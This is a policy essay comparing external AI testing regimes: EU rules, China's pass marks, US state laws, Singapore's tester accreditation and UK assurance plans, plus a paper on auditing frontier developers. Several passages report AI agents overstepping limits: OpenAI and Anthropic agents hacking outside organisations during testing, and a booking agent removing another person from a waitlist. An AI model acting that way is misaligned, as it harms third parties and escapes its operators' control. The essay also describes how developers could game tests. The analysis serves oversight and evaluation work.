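A signatory can skip external evaluators if its new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer, with regard to a particular risk. It must show that the new model scores no higher, apart from negligible gains, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, and it must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. This exemption is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, and it is unlikely to cover a new flagship, which developers sell on its higher scores. One weakness is that the earlier model can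 be one that was on the market before the Code came out, even if no outsider ever tested it, provided that the developer knows it well enough and has no good reason to think it unsafe.

A developer may also go ahead without outside testers if it looked for suitable ones and found none. The search has to start early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, so a rule with no exception could block a launch because no tester was available. But a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could offer poor terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. It would still have to justify the failed search to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces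 these rules.

### Whether developers will choose friendly testers

A developer that signs the Code picks its own evaluator, and will probably prefer one that is easy to work with. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to send the AI Office a report before launch, explaining why it chose the evaluator and how the findings affected its decision to release the model. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and, subject to confidentiality agreements, any available reports from external evaluators. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. A competent official who reads the samples should notice if the testers made only weak attempts to get dangerous output, such as simply asking the model for nerve gas.

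The Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing customers' data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. A lenient tester that misses an obvious problem before launch therefore risks having another evaluator publish it a few months later.

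These rules are good, and better than what most outside testers had before, but they still leave a lot to the developer. It writes the criteria for admitting evaluators after release and sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. A signatory promises to release a model only if the risks meet its risk criteria, but it judges this itself, and the external evaluator can't veto the release.

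The system therefore depends heavily on the AI Office. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the Code, the experts who led the drafting called for a large increase in the office's staff, to 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They recommended recruiting as Britain's AISI does, because it pays unusually well and sends headhunters to California. They thus wanted the regulator to hire like a state testing institute, even though developers would commission the tests. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules, and warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. The office would have to read each report less carefully as the number of reports grew.

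### The Commission's power to test for itself

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can fine a provider that fails to grant access. The rules for developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

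The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This protection is important because a developer that could read the test questions could train its next model on them. Signatories to the Code also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external test runs without the evaluators' permission.

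The regulation is also stricter about independence than the Code's list of qualifications. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. It doesn't have to reject an expert for having such a contract, which helps because many of the best private testers have probably worked for a large developer within the past year. The Commission can choose experts from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement, and the developer may object to its choice.

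In urgent cases, the Commission can even keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The US government did something similar to Anthropic in June, but the European power at least has published grounds. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also give the developer its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply.

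A duty on developers to commission independent tests is much more credible when the AI Office can also test models itself. The Office doesn't need to test every model, just as a tax authority doesn't need to audit every return, but companies have to believe that it could carry out a demanding test. It has had this power for only four months.

### The first cases

OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to be the first companies to face formal proceedings. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was looking into AI agents from both companies that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had said that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

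On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a European Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

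The incidents are an awkward first case for a law that requires testing, because the harm happened during tests. The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted in October that lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives that reading some support, because its signatories, among them both companies, recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law it is meant to explain. If the exemption covers these tests, the EU can demand evidence about a model that a company is about to sell, but has little say over the months in which the company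 finds out what the model can do.

### High-risk systems and notified bodies

The Act takes a different approach to AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of how people use them. A system that decides which customers are creditworthy would be high-risk, but the bank's customer-service agent probably would not. An outside organisation called a notified body has to check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. National authorities designate these bodies after assessing their competence.

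Many high-risk systems do not need this check. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for jobs, education, credit and most other listed uses assess themselves, without a notified body. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify faces at a distance, may also assess themselves if they have fully applied a recognised European standard or an official substitute. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body. AI in products such as lifts and medical devices follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often already involves a notified body. So the bank could choose whether to use outside testers for its loan system.

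A notified body works more like an examiner than a red team. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it starts by reviewing the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model only after trying every other reasonable way of checking. By contrast, an external evaluator under the Code may have the model from the first day, with most of its safeguards removed.

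But the notified body must refuse the certificate if the system does not conform, and give its reasons, whereas an evaluator under the Code can only write a critical report. The provider chooses the notified body, so it could still pick a friendly one, but it has to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. That makes it harder to apply to several at once and use the most favourable decision.

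None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the harmonised technical standards were not ready, so companies would have had to prove compliance without a finished benchmark. The Omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models.

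Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, notified bodies already approved to check products may assess high-risk AI in them under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Codes will define the scope of each body's designation, much like a scope of accreditation. One code covers generative AI, and another covers emerging technologies, explicitly including AI agents. When a high-risk system needs an outside check and comes from the same company as its underlying model, the AI Office will in many cases be responsible for the assessment. It will delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider will pay directly.

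A designation for generative AI will be as hard to assess as an accreditation in red teaming. The extra sixteen months will help only if someone uses them to write the missing methods.

### China's pass marks

Chinese regulators have been far more specific about what counts as a pass. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their services could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. No state institute has tested nearly that many models, which is one reason to make companies do most of the testing.

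The assessment follows TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard with the same basic design, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that wants to complete its filing has little reason to ignore it.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in services that need accuracy, such as medical advice. The provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with more questions on political and discriminatory content. The provider also has to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse to answer and one of questions it should not refuse.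 The assessor then draws random samples and compares the results with fixed thresholds.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
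| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The assessor checks the answers using human reviewers, keyword searches and classification software, and applies the 90 per cent mark to each method. A model that refused every question would never give a forbidden answer. To prevent developers from cheating this way, the test in the last row of the table uses a bank of questions the model should answer, including ordinary ones about China's political system, history and culture that a cautious developer might block.

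The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. If it does its own, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person responsible for the assessment's legal part must all sign the report. The company submits the report with its question banks to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there question the model themselves before the file goes to the national office. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice it works like an approval because a company can't launch without completing it.

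Any test that developers have to pass repeatedly will become easier for them unless someone else withholds part of it. A company that writes its own questions can easily train its model to answer them. Having the assessor draw a random 1,000 of the 2,000 questions does little to prevent this, because the company can prepare its model for all of them. Updating the bank helps, but the company writes the updates too. Questions from officials that the company has not seen are a better safeguard. The European rules on logging and stored test data matter for the same reason.

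The pass marks are also a poor guide to how well a model resists attack. A sample of 1,000 questions gives a fairly precise result, with a margin of error of about two percentage points at a score of 90 per cent. But this is a benchmark result, and an attacker can keep trying. A model that gives a dangerous answer to a particular request 2 per cent of the time could comfortably pass the Chinese test, yet fifty independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing that answer at least once.

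With pass marks, every company knows the standard in advance, and a small one can meet it without guessing what an official will think. Under the European Code, two developers can apply different limits to the same danger. China can be more exact partly because it mostly measures whether a model's answers are acceptable to the state, which its officials feel able to define, whereas there is no agreed figure for how much help with a cyberattack is too much.

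### California and New York

The two American state laws on frontier models require less than people might expect. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes their approach to using third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

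The law doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators. A developer could report that none was involved and still comply. A developer that falsely claimed to have used one would risk a penalty, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Some American bills would go further and have states license private verifiers.

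New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, who amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like California's law, the act relies on published frameworks and disclosure and doesn't impose a general duty to commission outside tests. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

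Disclosure is a small burden for developers, and it lets customers and journalists see which companies allow outside testing. It also gives developers a reason to invite a tester, since a public report that lists none looks bad. But readers learn little from an evaluator's name about how much access it had or how hard it tried. Companies that follow the European Code must already give the AI Office those details, so the state laws probably add most for developers that stayed out of the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

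## The case for accrediting private testing firms, and the case for waiting

A customer who learns from a Californian disclosure that an outside evaluator took part still can't tell whether the evaluator was any good. Companies that buy tests have the same problem. If the bank with the customer-service agent asks for bids, it might hear from a team that has spent years breaking language models and from a consultancy that opened its AI practice last spring. Both will promise thorough red teaming, and the bank will struggle to judge which is more capable because it lacks the expertise it is trying to hire.

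Singapore created its AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) to help companies choose AI testing firms. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that the government wants companies to get proper tests, but that they "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?" The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. Its reasoning, published on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), is that nobody has clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm, so businesses struggle to find capable ones, especially for technical testing, where specialists are scarce.

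The foundation understates the argument. Careful testing costs more than running a prepared script over a weekend. If buyers can't see the difference, they will tend to take the cheaper bid, and careful firms will have to cut corners or find other work. Some buyers may prefer a weak tester, because its clean report looks just like the one a careful tester would give a robust product.

Testing firms have asked for accreditation too. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion called it the "last mile" for companies like hers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Members of CREST, the security industry body that launched its own accreditation in August, wanted AI testing credentials to be easier to see, according to its chief executive (quoted in IoT Insider). In the United States, Desai (2026) asked "Who audits the AI auditors?"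 in *Schellman CEO*. All these people have something to gain. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and a testing firm will naturally favour accreditation if it expects to qualify.

Singapore also has a national motive. Teo said the country can't outspend the biggest investors in AI, so it wants to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people can trust the technology. Teo had compared AI in a February speech, *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), with aviation and healthcare, where passengers and patients rely on checks they never see. Teo thought AI agents would need at least technical tests, standards and outside firms to attest to their safety. AI TAP is meant to strengthen the supply of these firms.

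### How a firm gets accredited

A firm can apply if it sells technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, but not if it sells only testing software. The programme therefore suits products like the bank's agent. It leaves frontier models to other organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for safety risks.

The applicant states which tests it can run, and the AI Verify Foundation checks those claims against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for applications built on large language models. For instance, a firm that claims it can test whether a chatbot leaks personal data would presumably have to show that its method is at least as good as the one in the kit. The foundation expects "clear evidence and reasonable proof of findings". It does not mention a practical exam in its description of the programme. In such an exam, applicants would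 attack a system whose flaws the assessors already knew. This would be a more convincing check on a red team, because a firm can describe an excellent method and then carry it out badly.

The other four criteria concern the company. It needs a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. It must be financially sustainable, which matters to a client who will want a retest in six months, and have enough staff and capacity to do the work. The foundation also compares the services the firm advertises with what it can do. This may be the most valuable of the four checks, because any consultancy can advertise AI red teaming.

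The condition about business activity does little to improve the quality of tests. A bank in Singapore might get the best result from a small foreign team that visits once a year, but that team could struggle to qualify. The condition makes more sense as industrial policy, since the foundation also wants to build up a pool of local testers. The foundation has not published how much activity a firm needs to qualify.

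The foundation charges nothing for applications or accreditation, and says it wants to keep the barrier low for capable firms. This helps small specialists most, because a fee that a large accountancy firm would barely notice could deter them. The foundation also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers. Because it would be both assessing firms and promoting them, it would find it awkward to suspend one it had just recommended.

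Accreditation lasts 12 months. Firms then have to apply for renewal, which lets the foundation check that they have kept up and lets it change the criteria. A year is a short term for accreditation, but AI changes a lot in that time. Anthropic alone released several models between the programme's announcement in May 2026 and the first accreditations in October.

### What accreditation leaves out

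The foundation acknowledges that accreditation means only that a firm has shown it can test within a documented scope, for a defined range of risks. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that the systems the firm tests are free of risk, and the company that buys a test is still responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

The assessment excludes emergent risks, differences between deployments, risks from connecting an application to other companies' systems, and changes made after the test. It is reasonable for a tester to insist on these exclusions, but they cover much of what could go wrong at the bank, whose agent is dangerous mainly because it can look up accounts and move money. If the payment software comes from another supplier, the bank should explicitly ask the testers to include that connection and not assume that an accredited firm will.

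Accreditation here also covers more than red teaming. The Starter Kit covers hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A firm could in principle be accredited for measuring how often a chatbot invents facts without being good at attacking one, and a buyer could tell only from the scope of the firm's accreditation.

### The first five firms

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced the first accredited firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), Ng explained that accreditation recognises specific testing competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every kind of AI system.

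That makes the missing scopes a serious gap. In its launch notice, the AI Verify Foundation wrote that the firms had shown competence in their "accredited AI testing services", but it did not list them. Neither did AsiaOne or the Straits Times article *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). By comparison, SolaSec's American certificate, which anyone can read, lists the eighteen tests it covers.

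Four of the firms had already taken part in the latest round of the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme in which the foundation introduces testers to companies with AI applications. The foundation's recap names the systems they tested.

| Accredited firm | Systems tested in the latest Sandbox round |
|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | Jobstreet's job matching; a chatbot that gives children and young people emotional support; ST Engineering's AGILTrust |
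| Knovel Engineering | An accounting app with autonomous agents; a voicebot for training medical students; a property company's internal chatbot |
| PwC Singapore | None listed |
| Resaro | A legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law |
| Vulcan | A Thai bank group's internal chatbot in Thai and English; a retailer's customer-service chatbot |

This list shows that Vulcan has worked on customer-service chatbots, which would interest the bank, but unlike a scope of accreditation, it doesn't show whether the foundation accredited Vulcan to attack them.

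Several firms that had expressed interest in May were not in the first group. They include Asenion, as well as Advai and Ernst & Young, which Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* lists among the early candidates. They may have failed, applied late or decided not to apply. A published failure rate would be useful to buyers, because passing means very little if everyone passes.

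The foundation also knows some of its candidates well. Resaro describes itself as a founding and premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, which now accredits it. Some overlap was probably unavoidable, because good criteria would be hard to write without the help of the country's few testing firms. The accreditation would still be easier to trust if an outside body had made the decision.

### How earlier tests shaped the programme

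Singapore spent more than a year arranging tests before it accredited anybody. The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, matched 17 companies that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testers. They came from Singapore and eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation thought too much work on AI testing dealt with models rather than applications. An application connects a model to data sources and other software, so it can fail in more places. People also tolerate fewer errors from a clinical tool than from a shop's chatbot.

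The pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS agreed, saying that running tests and computing numbers was easy, while "knowing what tests to execute and how to interpret the results" was hard (AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* page). This makes accreditation difficult to design, because an assessor can quickly check a firm's procedure against a guideline but needs to see many engagements to assess its judgement.

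The Sandbox succeeded the pilot in July 2025. To take part, testers must show expertise in designing and scaling tests, with methods such as benchmarking and red teaming, and understand how testing a model differs from testing the application built on it. The application must be in use or intended for use. The foundation introduces the two sides, which agree on commercial terms and have three months to finish the tests and write a case study.

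By May 2026, the foundation had counted 30 tested applications from 14 sectors and 12 places. The total seems to include the pilot, since the pilot had 17 pairs and the latest round had 13. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) also dates the count from February 2025. Thirty is a respectable number for a programme that relied on volunteers, but it is a small base for deciding what counts as competent testing in fields as different as hiring and medicine.

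According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), test results stay between the tester and the company, and IMDA sees them only by agreement. Participants do publish how they designed the tests, which tools and thresholds they used, and what went wrong during testing. Few companies would have volunteered if required to publish their products' failures. But the foundation therefore has plenty of evidence about how testers describe their work and probably much less about which testers missed problems.

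The lessons went into the Starter Kits, which are voluntary guidelines. IMDA consulted on the kit for language-model applications after the pilot and released it in January 2026. It explains how to test for the four risks and comes with an open-source tool, Project Moonshot, that can run some of the tests. The foundation told Sandbox participants that they could depart from the kit but asked them to explain which parts they had found irrelevant, which was a good way to find out where it needed improvement.

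A second kit, for AI agents, came out on the same day as the first accreditations. Testers using it identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and then keep monitoring and retesting. They check every action an agent took, as well as its final answer. Ng gave the example of an agent trying to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list, which a tester who checked only whether the user got into the class would have missed.

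This newer kit suits the bank's agent better because the agent can refund fees. But the foundation can hardly have assessed the first five firms against a guideline that came out the day it announced them, unless it worked from a draft. Md Nur reported in May that the benchmark would be the existing guidelines for language-model applications. Some of the firms have certainly tested agents, but the bank should still ask whether its tester's accreditation covers agent testing.

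### Whether AI TAP uses ISO/IEC 17025

Judging by its published criteria, AI TAP doesn't use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for laboratories. The foundation sets the criteria and assesses the firms itself, and its description of the programme mentions neither that standard nor the Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body. The council separately accredits laboratories under its own schemes, and its *CAB Status Update* lists an information technology laboratory added in July 2026.

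AI TAP is accreditation in the ordinary sense, since it formally recognises that firms are competent. But it is not part of the system in which national accreditation bodies accredit laboratories. If a laboratory shows its 17025 accreditation to a customer in another country, the customer will probably know what the standard requires. A customer in Germany who receives a report from an AI TAP firm would first have to find out what AI TAP is.

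Singapore moved faster by doing it this way, going from announcement to accredited firms in five months. An assessor working under 17025 would have wanted a test method with known limits, and red teaming has no settled international one. Singapore does use the formal chain where standards exist. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) mentions a national accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

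The foundation calls AI TAP the first programme of its kind in Asia, which is plausible if "its kind" means recognising firms that test generative AI applications. South Korea's certification forum had already designated AI testing laboratories, but its first certificate went to a system for detecting surface defects. A Japanese buyer could use the red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute to question a tester, but following the guide doesn't earn a firm official recognition.

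### Britain's reasons for waiting

The British government looked at the same problem in its September 2025 roadmap and decided that accrediting firms would be premature. It had a larger market to think about. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance, which employed an estimated 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this could grow to £18.8 billion by 2035. (The trade association techUK expects something nearer six-fold growth over a decade, so nobody should rely on these forecasts much.)

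Ministers did not think the market was working well. They conceded that the quality of its services was unclear, and cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. People working in AI assurance could get certificates, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. These concerns resemble the AI Verify Foundation's. The government then weighed three ways of improving quality.

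One option was to certify the processes that assurance firms use, such as a risk assessment or a bias audit. A certified bias audit would be more consistent across firms, and a certificate based on an international standard could help British firms sell abroad. But firms often combine several processes for a client, so a buyer might get a service that was only partly certified. The government also worried about cost and delay. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed out because of the expense. Certification also makes it harder for a firm to adopt a better method.

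The government also considered accrediting firms, which it saw would give them a mark of credibility and let buyers look them up in UKAS's public database. Its main objection was that AI assurance covers too many different services. Reviewing a company's policies, looking for bias in a hiring tool and jailbreaking chatbots require different skills, so it is hard to write requirements that would suit every firm. There were also too few standards for accredited firms to work to. The government concluded that the market was "not yet mature enough to fully realise their potential benefits", referring to both accreditation and process certification.

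It suggested that, in the near term, accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to raise quality among assurance firms. An outside certifier would check that a firm was organised to deliver a consistent service. This would be weak evidence of a red-teaming firm's skill, because a well-organised firm can still consistently miss flaws. A developer's 42001 certificate has the same limitation.

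The government preferred to start with individuals. It wanted to build a profession with a code of ethics and an agreed list of skills, and eventually to have its members certified or registered. Its model was the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets competence standards for cybersecurity professionals. A firm could then point to its qualified staff, and employees could keep their credentials when they changed jobs. But the government thought it was too early to create a regulated professional body.

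It proposed to begin with auditors because auditing is relatively mature. The Alan Turing Institute had studied auditors' skills for the government and found that firms train them in-house, partly because the available courses are expensive and of little practical use. Auditors need to understand law, ethics and the wider effects of AI on society. Some of that knowledge would help a red team, but even an excellent auditor may have no experience of attacking systems. If the profession is built around auditing first, it could take a long time to include the people who do.

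### What Britain has built since

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after promising it. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the group. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose it to lead the group. The founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. None of them is a specialist red-teaming company, although techUK leads an advisory group for industry.

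The consortium has an initial term of one year. It is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assurance providers need from their clients. The mapping could help red teams soonest. Many clients are reluctant to give testers access to their systems, sometimes because they don't know what a tester needs, and a standard list would settle some of the questions about access in advance.

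The roadmap also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with applications opening in spring 2026. As part of it, the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for Britain's measurement standards, has set up a Centre for AI Measurement. In September, the centre asked testers, developers, buyers and regulators what they could not currently measure and where public support would help. According to *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026), the answers would help the centre decide which testing problems to tackle first. The call closed on 9 October, five days before Singapore named its accredited firms. The centre was still choosing its research questions, which is reasonable for a measurement laboratory but suggests that tested methods are some way off.

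UKAS has gone further with management systems by accrediting BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 work, which UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, called "a ground-breaking step in building confidence" (UKAS). BSI (2025) contrasted its new status with a possible "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors, a warning that also promoted its own services.

In August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems, the first time it had accredited a certifier of individuals in this field (PECB 2026). The roadmap's complaint that no certificates came from UKAS-accredited organisations is therefore out of date. The accreditation came before the consortium had finished its skills framework. But PECB's certificates, like BSI's accreditation, concern the way companies manage AI, so a red-teamer would still have to look outside UKAS accreditation for a British credential.

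Businesses have not waited for the government either. Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI had launched several assurance schemes in October, including one for the performance of large language models. With these schemes and CREST's accreditation, British buyers already have a choice of private labels, so delaying an official scheme would not keep the market unlabelled.

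### Whether standards have to come first

The two governments agree that standards are at an early stage, but they disagree about what to do until the standards are ready. Teo said in February that standards for AI agents were still in their "very early days", and British ministers had written something similar five months earlier.

Singapore's approach is to write a provisional guideline, test with it, accredit firms against it and revise all of this every year. In April 2026 it also proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox. If the proposal succeeds, Singaporean firms will have used something close to the international method before firms elsewhere. Countries that wait for standards before accrediting firms may have less influence over what those standards require.

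The British roadmap makes a good counterargument, that certifying assurance processes "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". The same could happen with AI TAP. The foundation calls the Starter Kit voluntary and open to revision, but many buyers will see only the word "accredited" and assume that experts have agreed on how to test a chatbot. Firms that want to keep their accreditation will also have a reason to follow the kit's recommendations, even where a more imaginative tester would try something else. This matters more for red teaming than for most kinds of testing, because real attackers will not limit themselves to the methods in the kit.

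Singapore has the better argument about the variety of services. Britain asked whether it could accredit the whole assurance industry, from policy reviews to bias audits, and sensibly decided that it couldn't. Singapore chose only technical testing of generative AI applications, and it recognises each firm only for particular competencies. Britain could also have chosen a single service. Its objection would still apply to a scheme that tried to cover every service at once, and the AI Verify Foundation may face the same problem if it expands.

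Britain's preference for individuals has some merit, because both countries are short of skilled testers and accreditation doesn't train any. Accrediting five firms may send more customers to the same few experts, who will then have less time for each job. A profession with recognised courses could increase the supply, but that will take years, and a bank that wants to launch an agent next month has to hire somebody now. The bank also needs to know about the firm, not just its staff, since even a brilliant tester can't do much in two days with no access to the logs.

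The policies are compatible, and Singapore would benefit from a British-style skills framework when it assesses applicants. For now, Singapore's approach seems better for application testing, mostly because mistakes are easy to correct. If the criteria prove poor, the foundation can change them, and the old accreditations will lapse within a year. But the foundation needs to publish what each firm is accredited to do. Britain's concern that the services are too different for one label is hard to dismiss while buyers can see that a firm is accredited but not which services the accreditation covers.

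## The case for auditing the whole company

If Singapore published the scope of every accredited firm and the bank hired the best one, the bank would learn a lot about its own agent but almost nothing about the company that made the agent's underlying model. The testers can't see how that developer protects its models from theft, what its staff do with unreleased models, or who decides that a new model is safe enough to sell.

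*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk comes from a developer's models and the software around them, from its computing hardware and what it runs there, and from how its managers make decisions about safety. Attacking the model it has on sale is therefore not enough to judge the developer. The paper proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company, using confidential information, to check whether its claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Adversarial testing would be part of this audit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which also examines an organisation, can be completed without it.

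The authors would leave most of this work to private auditors under public supervision. They think governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditing stops any one institution from holding too much power over AI. Five months after the paper came out, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, which makes the worry about power look more reasonable. Some of the 48 authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and could gain business from this arrangement.

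### How an accurate test can mislead

Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean a wrong conclusion about a company drawn from a correct finding about one part of it. They describe four ways to make this mistake.

A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, models adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. A red team may correctly report that the flagship model resists attack while the developer is also running a riskier model that the team did not test.

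The tested system can also change. If the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool, the bank's agent may behave differently even though the model is the same. The paper therefore recommends that each audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes.

A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause that harm when it works as an agent and takes many small steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

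Finally, a company may secure its internal systems poorly even if it protects its public service well. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the filters that the red team tested. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

The best example came after publication, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during the companies' own tests. A red team hired to attack the products on sale would not have examined how the developers ran those tests, but an auditor with access to the whole company could have.

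The argument is convincing for judgements about developers. The authors also claim that an audit of a company that builds on somebody else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. That seems too strong for the bank. If a human has to approve every refund, that control works even if the developer guards its weights carelessly. But the bank depends on the developer for anything it can't control itself, such as what happens to customers' data on the developer's servers.

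### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company is doing badly.

Level 1, or limited assurance, covers a single system. The auditor sends the model questions from outside, much as a customer would, but gets several versions of it, can read its chain of thought, and can switch off the classifiers that block dangerous inputs and outputs. The auditor also reads some internal documents and interviews key staff. Adversarial testing consists of limited red teaming and private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working exploits. The auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and so could miss a gap between its documented and actual practices and would have little chance of catching deliberate concealment.

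The paper places the best current practice at level 1 and counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first such audits. External evaluations under the European Code of Practice would probably also be around this level, given the time and access evaluators get.

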